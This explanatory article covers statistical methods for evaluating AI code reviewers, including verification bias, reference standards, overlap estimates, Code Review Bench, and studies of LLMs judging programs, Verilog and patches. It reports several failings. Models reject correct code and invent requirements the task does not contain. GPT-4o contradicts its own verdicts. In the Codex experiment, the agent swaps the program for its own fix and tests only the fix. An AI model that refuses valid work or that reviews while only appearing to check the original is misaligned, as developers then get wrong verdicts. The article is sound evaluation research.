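Precision and recall don't require a count of sound places, which makes them convenient for benchmarks of reviewers that leave many comments. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the criterion moves. The F1 score combines the two at a single operating point:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

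Reviewer A has an F1 of 0.73 on its usual team. Its F1 would be 0.43 on the careful team and 0.84 on a team where half of all changes are faulty. Its point on the ROC plot would be the same for all three teams, because sensitivity depends only on the faulty changes and the false-positive rate only on the sound ones. F1 varies because it includes precision, which depends on the proportion of changes that are faulty. The ROC point could still move if the faults on the careful team were harder to spot.

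F1 is hard to interpret without a baseline. A tool that flags every change has an F1 of 0.33 if 20% of changes are faulty and 0.67 if half are. Reviewer B's F1 on the usual team is 0.31, slightly worse than flagging everything, even though reviewer B has some ability to tell faulty changes from sound ones.

F1 also gives a missed fault and a false flag the same weight, even when one does more harm than the other, and treats all faults as equally important. In their own set of 150 code samples, Kumar and colleagues found that Haiku had a higher F1 than Sonnet (0.365 against 0.343). When they gave critical findings four times the weight of medium ones, and low-severity findings half the weight of medium ones, Sonnet scored higher (0.543 against 0.485).

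The ROC plot is better for comparing reviewers across test sets with different shares of faulty changes. It is also more useful for predicting how a reviewer will do on a new team, because an evaluator can calculate precision from the plot's two rates and that team's share of faulty changes. Park notes that medicine generally prefers ROC curves because precision-recall curves leave out healthy people whom the test correctly cleared. For the same reason, ROC curves suit a team that wants to know how often its sound changes will get a clean review.

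For comments on individual faults, the AFROC curve, like the ordinary ROC curve, does not shift with the prevalence of faulty changes, because its horizontal axis uses only sound changes. The FROC curve averages false comments over all changes, so it can shift with prevalence if the reviewer makes more false comments on faulty changes than on sound ones.

Precision-recall curves show developers what to expect better than ROC curves do, provided that faults are as common in the test as in their own code. They also make it obvious when faults are so rare that many flags are false. The cautious version of reviewer A, with a sensitivity of 42% and a false-positive rate of 1%, looks excellent on an ROC plot, but if only one change in 200 is faulty, this reviewer makes nearly five false flags for every true one.

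## How can an evaluator find missed faults and decide which comments are true?

To calculate sensitivity, d′ or an ROC curve, an evaluator needs to know how many faults are in the changes that the reviewer passed, and a team's records don't contain that number. The evaluator also needs to know which flags are true. Experts have to spend time finding out both, and evaluators tend to use that time on the flags, because a flag at least shows where to look.

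Suppose reviewer D flags 100 of 1,000 changes. Experts check all 100 flags and find that 60 are true. They also check a random sample of 90 of the 900 changes that D did not flag, and find faults in 4 of them. As before, each faulty change has one fault, and a true flag identifies it.

| | Flagged | Passed and audited | Passed, not audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 60 | 4 | ? |
| **Sound** | 40 | 86 | ? |
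| **Total** | 100 | 90 | 810 |

Among the changes that experts examined, reviewer D caught 60 of 64 faults, or 94%. But the audit covered only a tenth of the passed changes, so the 4 missed faults it found imply about 40 among all passed changes. Reviewer D therefore caught 60 of about 100 faults, a sensitivity of about 60%. The partial audit also makes reviewer D's false-positive rate look worse than it is. Reviewer D wrongly flagged 40 of the 126 fault-free changes in the examined set, or 32%, but there were about 900 fault-free changes overall, so the actual rate is about 4%.

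Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when flagged items are more likely than unflagged ones to get a definitive check. In medicine, that check is often a biopsy, which doctors have little reason to perform after a normal test result.

### Correcting for the missing checks

Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983. Let $N_f$ and $N_p$ be the numbers of flagged and passed changes, $t$ the share of checked flags that are true, and $m$ the share of audited passes that are faulty. Then

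$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{N_f\,t}{N_f\,t + N_p\,m}$$

For reviewer D this is 60/(60 + 40). The formula also works if experts check only a random sample of the flags. Weighting each checked item by the inverse of its probability of being checked gives the same answer. Each audited pass then counts ten times and each flag once. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) builds on this method.

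The correction assumes that, among changes with the same verdict from the reviewer, faulty ones are no more likely to be checked than sound ones. A random audit guarantees this, but an audit of the changes that made somebody uneasy doesn't. If that kind of audit found 10 faults in 90 changes, the formula would give 100 missed faults and a sensitivity of 38%, understating the reviewer's sensitivity.

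A correction for verification bias can depend on a single case. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analysed 403 men who had each taken three prostate screening tests. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because a computer program had spotted a lesion on his scan. The correction has to extrapolate from him to the other 220. If his biopsy had found a significant cancer, the formula would have assigned one to every man in the group. The paper repeats the standard advice to verify a random share of the negatives.

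Even a properly random audit can leave a lot of uncertainty. With 4 faults found in 90 changes, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate is 1.2% to 11%. That corresponds to between 11 and 99 missed faults, and a sensitivity between 38% and 85%.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates this weakness with a study of 500 patients, in which 40 of the 400 with normal scans have a biopsy. One patient's biopsy result can change the scan's corrected sensitivity by more than ten percentage points. The corrected sensitivity is 100% if none of the 40 has cancer, 87% if one does, 77% if two do, and 57% if five do.

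They then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease, using a test with a true AUC of 0.75. When everyone had the definitive check, 95% of the simulated studies gave an AUC between 0.73 and 0.77. When only 10% had it, mostly people with high test results, the corrected AUC was about right on average, but the range widened to between 0.58 and 0.86. This made the study of 5,000 people about as informative as a study of 100 people who all had the definitive check.

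The number of misses an audit finds matters more than the number of items it covers. In a second set of simulations, Cronin and Vickers checked 60% of people but almost nobody with a low test result, and the range was just as wide. By contrast, the corrected sensitivity in a published heart study with 32 false negatives was fairly stable. It was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 false negatives or 62% with 40.

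Missed faults are harder to find when the reviewer is good, because there are fewer of them. An evaluator is more likely to find them by asking the reviewer to rate its suspicion of each change it passes, then auditing more of the changes it rated slightly suspicious. The weights must then account for each change's chance of being audited.

### What the flags alone can show

If nobody can afford an audit, checked flags can still show which of two reviewers finds more faults. Counting flags was enough to compare reviewers A and B because they had the same precision. Checking the flags removes that condition. Suppose reviewer E examines the same 1,000 changes as reviewer D and makes 80 flags, of which 45 are true. Then

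$$\frac{\text{sensitivity of D}}{\text{sensitivity of E}} = \frac{60/\text{faults}}{45/\text{faults}} = 1.33$$

Reviewer D catches a third more faults than reviewer E. Both reviewers examined the same sound changes, so D's false-positive rate is 40/35, or about 1.14, times E's.

*Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* reports ratios of this kind for three screening tests that the same women took, because only those with a positive result got the definitive check. It also reports absolute sensitivities, assuming that a woman who is negative on all three tests almost certainly has no disease. That assumption may be reasonable for three tests that look for different signs, but it would be bold for three AI reviewers that rely on similar language models.

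Without some such assumption, the absolute values could fall anywhere in a wide range. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a hypothetical case of 82 patients, of whom 21 are negative on both of two scans and have no biopsy, so nobody can calculate either scan's sensitivity. Suppose reviewers D and E together flag 145 different changes and find 78 different faults, 27 of which both reviewers flag. The other 855 changes could contain no faults or, in principle, 855, so reviewer D's sensitivity could be anywhere between 6% and 77%.

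### Deciding what counts as a fault

The experts in these examples never make mistakes. A real evaluator must rely on a reference standard, which is a procedure for deciding whether a fault is there, and every available procedure gets some cases wrong.

An evaluator can plant faults in code, which gives an exact count of how many of them the reviewer misses. Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, tested several products this way on 100 real pull requests to which it had added 580 issues. But the original code has faults of its own, and the evaluator may mark a correct comment about one of them as false. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, especially if a language model wrote them and the reviewer runs on a similar model. Tests that plant errors in scientific papers have the same problem.

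An evaluator can avoid the artificiality by using later bug fixes. The evaluator traces each fix back to the change that introduced the bug and checks whether the reviewer would have caught it. These faults were real, and somebody cared enough to repair them. However, changes that nobody has fixed may still contain bugs that haven't surfaced. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the same problem in studies that judged scans for early multiple sclerosis by whether patients later developed the disease. Follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years, and the shorter studies tended to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity.

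The evaluator also has to run the reviewer on old changes that it never reviewed. If the reviewer was already in use, authors will have fixed many of the faults it flagged before they merged the change. The bugs that needed a later fix would then mostly be ones the reviewer missed or ones it flagged and authors ignored.

Tests take less effort and are more objective. A failing test is good evidence of a fault if the test itself is correct, but a passing test is much weaker evidence that the code is sound. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real projects, grades solutions by running tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The maintainers would have rejected many that had passed the tests. Maintainers can reject working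 code for its style, though, so not every rejection reveals a fault that the tests missed.

Comments from human reviewers are plentiful, but they are a very incomplete list of faults. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 391 issues that people had raised in 200 pull requests. Six language models then reviewed the same code, and 80 engineers checked 2,145 of the resulting comments, which added 1,114 issues for a total of 1,505. Judged against the human comments alone, a reviewer that found exactly these 1,505 issues would have had a precision of 26%.

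Pavlou and colleagues give a medical parallel, a study of chest scans for COVID-19 that used a single laboratory test as the standard and put the scans' specificity at 25%. The test misses some early infections, so some of the scans' "false alarms" were probably correct.

The longer list has a different bias. All five models that Zhang, Yu and colleagues evaluated had also supplied candidate issues for it. A fault that only a newer model can find would be missing from the list, and reporting it would lower that model's measured precision. Review comments also showed the engineers where to look, and nobody searched as hard in code without them. Pavlou and colleagues call this second problem diagnostic review bias. An evaluator can reduce it by having experts search a mix of flagged and unflagged changes before they see any flags.

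*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, advises against sending experts only the cases where the reviewer and the human comments disagree. Medical researchers call this practice discrepancy analysis. It saves money, but the experts never recheck false claims on which the reviewer and the humans agree, so the corrections mostly favour the reviewer.

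A panel of experts who judge every case is probably the best general standard for code review, but the experts may not know the project well, and their verdicts depend on what they are asked. A language model can judge thousands of comments instead of the panel if experts measure its error rates on a sample. The evaluator can then use the formula that recovers precision from an acceptance rate, replacing the developer's decision with the model's verdict.

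Suppose the judge normally accepts 90% of true flags and 10% of false ones. It would accept 58 of reviewer D's 100 flags, and the formula would correctly give a precision of 60%. But if the judge and reviewer D run on the same model, the judge may make the same misreadings. If it accepts half of reviewer D's false flags, it accepts 74 flags, and the formula gives a precision of 80%.

### Estimating unseen faults from overlap

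When experts have checked the flags of two reviewers, the overlap between them gives an estimate of what both missed. Reviewer E found 45 faults, and reviewer D also found 27 of those. If E's finds are a fair sample of all the faults, then D's sensitivity is about 27/45, or 60%. Since D found 60 faults, there must be about 100:

$$\text{total faults} \approx \frac{60 \times 45}{27} = 100$$

The two reviewers found 78 different faults between them, so about 22 remain.

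Biologists estimate fish populations by catching some fish, marking them, putting them back, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. In 1992, Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories applied this method to software inspection, in which several people read the same document separately. The estimate of how many faults remained helped a team decide whether to inspect the document again. An evaluator can also plant faults to serve as the marked fish. If a reviewer finds 60% of the planted faults, it has perhaps found 60% of the natural ones too.

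The overlap estimate of 100 has a margin of error of about 17 either way from chance alone. The audit of 90 passed changes gives a wider range, from 71 to 159. The overlap method is more precise because it also assumes that one reviewer finding a fault makes the other no more or less likely to find it.

That assumption is usually wrong, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 faults are easy and 50 are hard:

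| | Found by D | Found by E | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy (50)** | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| **Hard (50)** | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | 60 | 45 | 34 |

Within each group the reviewers are independent, but the overall overlap is now 34 instead of 27. The formula gives 79 faults in total and a sensitivity of 76% for reviewer D, but the true values are 100 and 60%. Faults that neither reviewer can find cause a larger error because they don't affect the overlap at all. Adding 50 of them would leave the estimate unchanged but reduce D's true sensitivity to 40%. Reviewers that specialise in different kinds of fault overlap too little, so the formula overestimates the total.

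In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues used real inspection data to compare several versions of the method. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. The researchers recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

AI reviewers clearly aren't independent either. In *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI reviewers examined the same 50 pull requests, in which experts had listed 136 issues. All 20 missed the same six issues. The typical commercial product caught 47%, and if every reviewer had independently caught issues at that rate, the chance that all 20 would miss a given one would be about 3 in a million. Four of the six were minor points of style that many reviewers would skip on purpose, but a shared habit of skipping them would still distort an overlap estimate.

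Latent-class analysis doesn't require anybody to check the flags. It treats whether each change has a fault as unknown, and finds the prevalence of faults and the reviewers' sensitivities and false-positive rates that best fit the pattern of flags. With three reviewers, each change has eight possible patterns, from "nobody flagged it" to "all three did". The patterns' shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three false-positive rates. The data are therefore just enough to estimate the unknowns if the reviewers flag independently of one another, both among faulty changes and among sound ones, but no data are left over to test that assumption.

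Adding reviewers helps, and statisticians have developed models that allow for dependence between reviewers. But Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different forms of dependence all fitted the data well yet gave different estimates of sensitivity. This is a serious drawback for AI reviewers, because if three of them misread code in the same way, their agreement will count as strong evidence of a fault in a model that assumes independence.

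### Code Review Bench

The larger, online part of Code Review Bench, a benchmark run by the AI company Martian, is meant to work without experts. Every day Martian collects public GitHub pull requests that AI reviewers have commented on, and by November 2026 it had judged more than 500,000. For each merged pull request, a language model (GPT-5 Nano) lists the reviewer's suggestions, lists the issues that later commits fixed, and matches the two. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixes that match a suggestion.

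The instructions to the model describe the fixes as "the actual problems that existed in the code the bot reviewed". But some of the fixes exist only because the reviewer asked for them. Suppose a change has ten faults. The reviewer points out four, and the author fixes three of those and two others that the reviewer missed. Three of the five fixes match a suggestion, so the recall is 60%, although the reviewer found only 40% of the faults. If the author had made no other fixes, the recall would have been 100%. In general,

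$$\text{recall in the benchmark} = \frac{\text{fixes that match a suggestion}}{\text{fixes that match a suggestion} + \text{other fixes}}$$

Faults that nobody fixed don't appear in this formula at all.

Suppose the reviewer also asks for a check that the rest of the program makes unnecessary, and the author adds it to avoid an argument. The model is told to reject suggestions about problems that weren't real, but the comment has put a matching fix on its list of supposedly real problems. If the model counts the match, the mistaken comment raises the reviewer's precision from 75% to 80% and its recall from 60% to 67%.

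Pavlou and colleagues call this incorporation bias. Their example is a study of how well scans detect blockages in shunts, which drain fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as blocked if surgeons decided to operate, but the surgeons had seen the scans.

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the online part measures usefulness to developers rather than absolute quality, and that it never counts issues missed by both the reviewer and the developer. Its precision is an acceptance rate with a fairly strict rule. Its recall is harder to interpret because it depends on how many other problems people fix. Average recall was 42% overall, but 37% on pull requests where at least two other people had commented. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues suggest that those changes were more complex. Human reviewers may also have raised more issues that developers then fixed, which would lower the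 recall of an equally good AI reviewer.

They checked the matching by having experts repeat it for 125 suggestions. Leaving out the 14 cases where the experts were unsure, the experts confirmed 46 of the model's 53 matches and found 9 more among the 58 suggestions that it hadn't matched. For a reviewer with 60% of its suggestions matched, this implies a corrected figure of

$$0.6 \times \frac{46}{53} + 0.4 \times \frac{9}{58} \approx 58\%$$

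so the model's errors nearly cancel out. It would be a mistake to calculate the model's sensitivity (46/55) and false-positive rate (7/56) directly from this sample and put them into the inversion formula, which would give 67%. The sample contained about equal numbers of matched and unmatched suggestions, so those two rates suffer from verification bias themselves. The correction also shrinks differences between reviewers. If the model makes errors at the same rates for all of them, a 10-point gap in precision becomes about 7 points.

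Accurate matching can't show whether the comments were right, so experts also judged 150 comments against the code. They rated 24% accurate, 53% partly accurate and 23% inaccurate. The code they saw included later commits, and many of the "partly" ratings were for faults that somebody had already fixed. After adjusting for this, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues estimated that 61% of the comments were about real issues. Products that the experts rated as more accurate also tended to have higher precision online, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 products. However, some products had only six or seven comments in the sample.

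The same 11 products can also be ranked on the benchmark's offline part, the 50 pull requests with 136 listed issues. The correlation between the online and offline rankings was 0.69 for precision, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.94. It was 0.53 for recall, which could be chance, and −0.05 for F1. The online part therefore seems to be a rough guide to which products have higher precision, but there is little evidence that it shows which ones miss fewer faults.

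The offline list isn't a perfect standard either. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues found 41 concerns missing from the list, each raised by at least three unrelated products. Many of those they inspected were real bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten products had reported. At least three of the listed issues were wrong or debatable. Each time people went through the 50 pull requests again, they found real issues that earlier passes had missed.

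The online part is more convincing for detecting changes in a product. It detected five shifts in F1 for which Martian also had offline results from before and after, and the offline scores moved in the same direction each time. The circularity matters less here, as long as an update doesn't also change how persuasive the comments are.

An evaluator can run a reviewer on live pull requests without showing anyone its comments. If a developer then makes a fix that matches a hidden comment, the comment didn't prompt the fix, so the match is independent evidence that the comment was right. Hidden comments without a matching fix may still be true, so experts would have to check a sample of them. Experts would also have to check a sample of the changes that the reviewer passed, to look for faults it missed.

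## How well do AI reviewers separate faulty code from sound code?

Researchers can test a reviewer on programs already labelled correct or buggy, instead of searching real changes for faults it missed. The reviewer's verdicts give both error rates directly, and researchers can use these to calculate d′ (discrimination) and c (readiness to object). Most of these tests use short programs and require only a yes-or-no verdict, and reviewers do far better on them than on whole changes.

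### Models that reject correct programs

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B on 737 pairs of short Python programs from three public benchmarks. Each pair had one correct program and one buggy one. Each model read a written requirement and one program, and had to decide without running any code whether the program met the requirement. The shortest prompt asked only for yes or no. A longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

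The models rejected a lot of correct code, and usually more of it with the longest prompt. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs with the shortest prompt and 73% with the longest. It also stopped accepting buggy programs, but it had accepted only 4 of 164 to begin with. The longest prompt therefore caught 4 more bugs and rejected 77 more correct programs. Other models reacted less strongly, and asking Mistral only for an explanation made it more lenient on the same benchmark. (Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so their "false negatives" are false alarms in the usual terms of code review.)

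Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half described a supposed logic error, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task.

The models had to give their verdict before their explanation, so the explanation could not have changed the verdict unless a model reasoned privately first. The request for an explanation seems to have affected the verdicts itself. A prompt that includes instructions for what to do after a "no" may suggest that "no" is the expected answer. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program and then argued that the program was correct.

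### The replication

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. Farrag first audited the three benchmarks and found that the tests for MBPP, the largest, defined checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 tasks, and eight defective programs labelled correct were counted 46 times in total.

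The audit left 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones, including some Java translations. With the shortest prompt, the models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones. With the longest, they rejected 16.0% of the correct programs and accepted 0.8% of the buggy ones.

Some of the rejections counted as false were correct. Farrag looked for inputs that would break the programs labeled correct and found defects in 79 that had passed the audit. One program was meant to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. After Farrag corrected the labels, the false-rejection rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%.

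The table gives d′ and c for each set of results, with a buggy program as the signal. A negative c means the reviewers lean toward objecting.

| Models and labels | Prompt | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | Shortest | 41.9% | 11.5% | 1.4 | −0.50 |
| | Longest | 60.7% | 7.9% | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| Farrag, original labels | Shortest | 14.9% | 6.8% | 2.5 | −0.23 |
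| | Longest | 20.3% | 5.6% | 2.4 | −0.38 |
| Farrag, audited labels | Shortest | 10.6% | 1.0% | 3.6 | −0.54 |
| | Longest | 16.0% | 0.8% | 3.4 | −0.71 |
| Farrag, corrected labels | Shortest | 3.7% | 1.0% | 4.1 | −0.27 |
| | Longest | 5.9% | 0.8% | 4.0 | −0.42 |

Incorrect labels made the newer models look much worse than they were. With the longest prompt, their false-rejection rate is 20.3% by the original labels and 5.9% by the corrected ones. The comparison is inexact because the audited and corrected sets include Java. The corrected rate may also be slightly too low, since Farrag looked hardest for defects in the programs that the models had rejected.

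Wrong labels can't explain most of the original result, though. With the same labels and scoring, the older models rejected 60.7% of the programs labeled correct, and the newer ones rejected 20.3%. Nobody has measured how much the wrong labels added to the 60.7%. If they added about 14 points, as they did for the newer models, the older models still rejected nearly half of all correct programs.

With every set of labels, the longest prompt lowers d′ slightly and makes c more negative. On the audited labels, d′ falls from about 3.6 to 3.4 and c from −0.54 to −0.71. The longest prompt therefore mainly makes the models more likely to object, and has little effect on how well they tell correct programs from buggy ones.

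The small drop in d′ may not be real. The d′ values come from rates pooled across models, and the models differ a lot. With the shortest prompt, GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8% of correct programs and GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9%. Applying z to each model's false-rejection rate and then averaging would add 0.10 to d′ for the shortest prompt and 0.05 for the longest. Pooling also distorts the miss rates, which are based on very few errors. The fall from 1.0% to 0.8% involves about ten of roughly 3,700 verdicts, but it adds 0.08 to d′.

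The calculation also assumes that the evidence varies equally for correct and buggy programs. If it varied three times as much for buggy ones, both prompts would lie on the same ROC curve and discrimination wouldn't have changed. The shift toward objecting is more certain, because all six models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt.

The value of the longest prompt depends on what happens after a rejection. Farrag estimates that if 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, the prompt adds about two false rejections but also produces nine fixes that pass the task's tests. About 35% of its rejections would be wrong, compared with 12% if 30 of every 100 programs were buggy.

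Running code can help a reviewer avoid false rejections. Jin and Chen ran each rejected program alongside the model's proposed fix, and overturned the rejection if the two behaved the same or if the fix failed where the original passed. On HumanEval, this filter raised d′ from about 1.7 to 2.7, though the gain is partly circular because the filter used the benchmark's own tests. For Farrag's newer models, d′ stayed at about 3.6, and the filter acted mostly like a higher criterion for rejecting code.

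A reviewer that can run code may test the wrong program. Farrag gave 300 HumanEval programs to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex caught every bug but rejected 18% of the correct programs. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them it first replaced the program with its own fix and then tested only the fix. Those tests could not show whether the original program was wrong.

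### Hardware code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested AI reviewers on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 specifications, each with a correct module and a buggy one. Most of the buggy modules are failed attempts by language models, and engineers introduced the other bugs by hand. The reviewers saw one module at a time and couldn't simulate it.

| Model | Buggy modules missed | Correct modules rejected | d′ | c |
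|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 4.0 | −0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.9 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 2.4 | −0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 2.1 | −0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1.9 | −1.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.9 | −0.21 |

Mahmud also tested Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b. Llama was the only one of the 12 reviewers to miss more than 3.5% of the bugs. GPT-4.1 caught nearly every bug partly because it rejected most of the code it reviewed.

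An acceptance rate would probably rank these reviewers fairly well. On a team where 20% of modules are buggy, 93% of Haiku's rejections would be right, compared with 29% of GPT-4.1's. The two catch nearly the same share of bugs, so Haiku's higher precision makes it the better reviewer.

The benchmark also tests whether planted bugs are easier to find than natural ones. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a natural bug and a planted one, made with a single small change such as a swapped operator. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and only 9 of 504 planted ones. They rejected the correct modules about equally often in both tests, so d′ from the pooled rates is 2.4 with natural bugs and 2.9 with planted ones.

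By default, the models gave a verdict and then a reason. In 15 answers, the reason contradicted the verdict. For example, Gemma 4 labeled a module correct, but its reasoning then showed that the module computed XOR when the specification required XNOR. When Mahmud prompted the models to give the reason first and trace the circuit step by step, they got all 15 right.

Most of the benefit depended on putting the reason before the verdict. On the three models that gained most, this change alone raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Adding the instruction to trace the circuit but keeping the verdict first lowered accuracy by 1 point, and making both changes raised it by 13. This may explain why asking for explanations didn't help in Jin and Chen's experiment, where the explanation came after the verdict and so couldn't inform it.

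Similar gains in accuracy can still have different causes. Making both changes raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini by between 11 and 12 points each. Gemma rejected far fewer correct modules (15.8% instead of 38.6%) without missing more bugs. Its d′ rose from 2.10 to 2.81, which means it got better at telling faulty modules from correct ones. GPT-4.1 mini also rejected fewer correct modules (18.4% instead of 53.5%), but its miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. Its d′ rose only from 1.85 to 1.98, while its c went from −1.01 to −0.09, so it mostly became less inclined to reject modules.

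Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each module and took each model's majority vote, but this didn't help any of them. The models gave the same verdict all five times on more than nine in ten modules, so their mistakes weren't random and voting couldn't remove them.

A model can also reject a buggy module for the wrong reason. In an audit of 1,309 correct rejections, 94% of the explanations named the real bug, but weaker models did much worse. Llama rejected 74% of the buggy modules and named the bug in only 41% of them. It also rejected 41% of the correct modules. A yes-or-no test counts every rejection of a buggy module as correct, even though a developer would find many of the comments useless.

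### Patches that pass the tests

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found the opposite pattern of errors. The study used 90 patches that AI agents wrote to resolve issues in Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. They could read the whole codebase and run code. The prompt told them to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

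Depending on the model and setting, the reviewers accepted 45–78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6–20% of the correct ones. The table gives the results for the largest and smallest models.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches rejected (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 18 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Opus, medium | 29 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.76 |
| Opus, high | 30 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.73 |
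| Haiku, low | 12 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.18 |
| Haiku, medium | 20 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Haiku, high | 27 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.61 |

Going from low to medium effort, Opus caught 11 more wrong patches without rejecting any more correct ones, so the extra effort seems to have made it better at telling them apart. Haiku caught 8 more wrong patches but also rejected 5 more correct ones, so it mainly became more likely to reject patches in general. At high effort, Haiku caught more wrong patches and rejected fewer correct ones.

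These d′ values are rough because there were few correct patches. A reviewer that rejects 2 of 35 correct patches could have a true rejection rate for such patches anywhere from about 2% to 19%. That uncertainty alone would put Opus's d′ at high effort between 1.0 and 2.3.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the feedback still identified the defect, and in another 64 it identified part of it. Across all reviews of wrong patches, the models identified the defect in 52% but both identified it and rejected the patch in only 29%. A developer who read the comments would therefore learn more than one who saw only the verdicts. But Shen and colleagues didn't code the feedback on correct patches that the models accepted, so it is unknown how often those comments raised false alarms.

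Some of these acceptances may have been right. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a language model judged that the issue didn't require the behaviour that the stronger test checked. It judged that the issue clearly required it for only six. Opus accepted one of those six at medium or high effort, though six patches are too few to support a firm conclusion. Similarly, in 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer identified a real defect that Django's official fix also has. Both error rates therefore depend heavily on how strictly one reads the issue.

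Having already seen the official fixes didn't seem to help Opus either. Given only an issue's text, it could reproduce about two-thirds of the lines in the official fixes, not counting lines already in the issue. At high effort, it accepted 57% of wrong patches for issues whose fix it could reproduce completely and 31% for issues whose fix it could reproduce partly. The issues with fully memorized fixes may have been harder to review, or Opus may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it had memorized.

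### Reviewing whole changes

*CR-Bench-v2* has AI reviewers comment on pull requests, which is closer to ordinary code review than judging whether a single function is correct. To choose the pull requests, Pereira and colleagues took known bugs from SWE-bench and traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it. The reviewers could write as many comments as they liked, and language models judged whether any comment identified the known bug.

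One study tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B on 174 pull requests, with each model reviewing the changes once in a single pass and once with rounds of rechecking. With rechecking, GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the bugs and GPT-5.2 found 33.0%, the best results in the study. Both found nearly half of the high-severity bugs but about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1% of the known bugs, but the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team using it might accept most of its comments and never learn that the tool had missed more than nine in ten bugs like these.

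Rechecking increased both the detection rate and the share of useful comments for all four models. In the first version of CR-Bench, Pereira and colleagues had found that rechecking caught more bugs but produced more noise, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Every pull request again contains a known bug, so the results can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate or d′.

AI reviewers raise even fewer of the concerns that people raise about text that no test can check. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied changes to the files that tell AI coding agents how to behave in a repository. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode raised only 1.3–3.9% of the human reviewers' concerns, which included whether a rule was necessary or out of date. This measures agreement with people rather than how well the tools detect faults, and the tools may have raised valid concerns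 that the people did not.

### Why the results differ

Differences between models can't explain all of this. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a d′ of 3.9 on Verilog modules but between 0.5 and 1.2 on Django patches. In an additional analysis, Shen and colleagues found that the choice of patch explained 56% of the variation in whether a reviewer caught the problem, while the model and effort setting explained only 5%.

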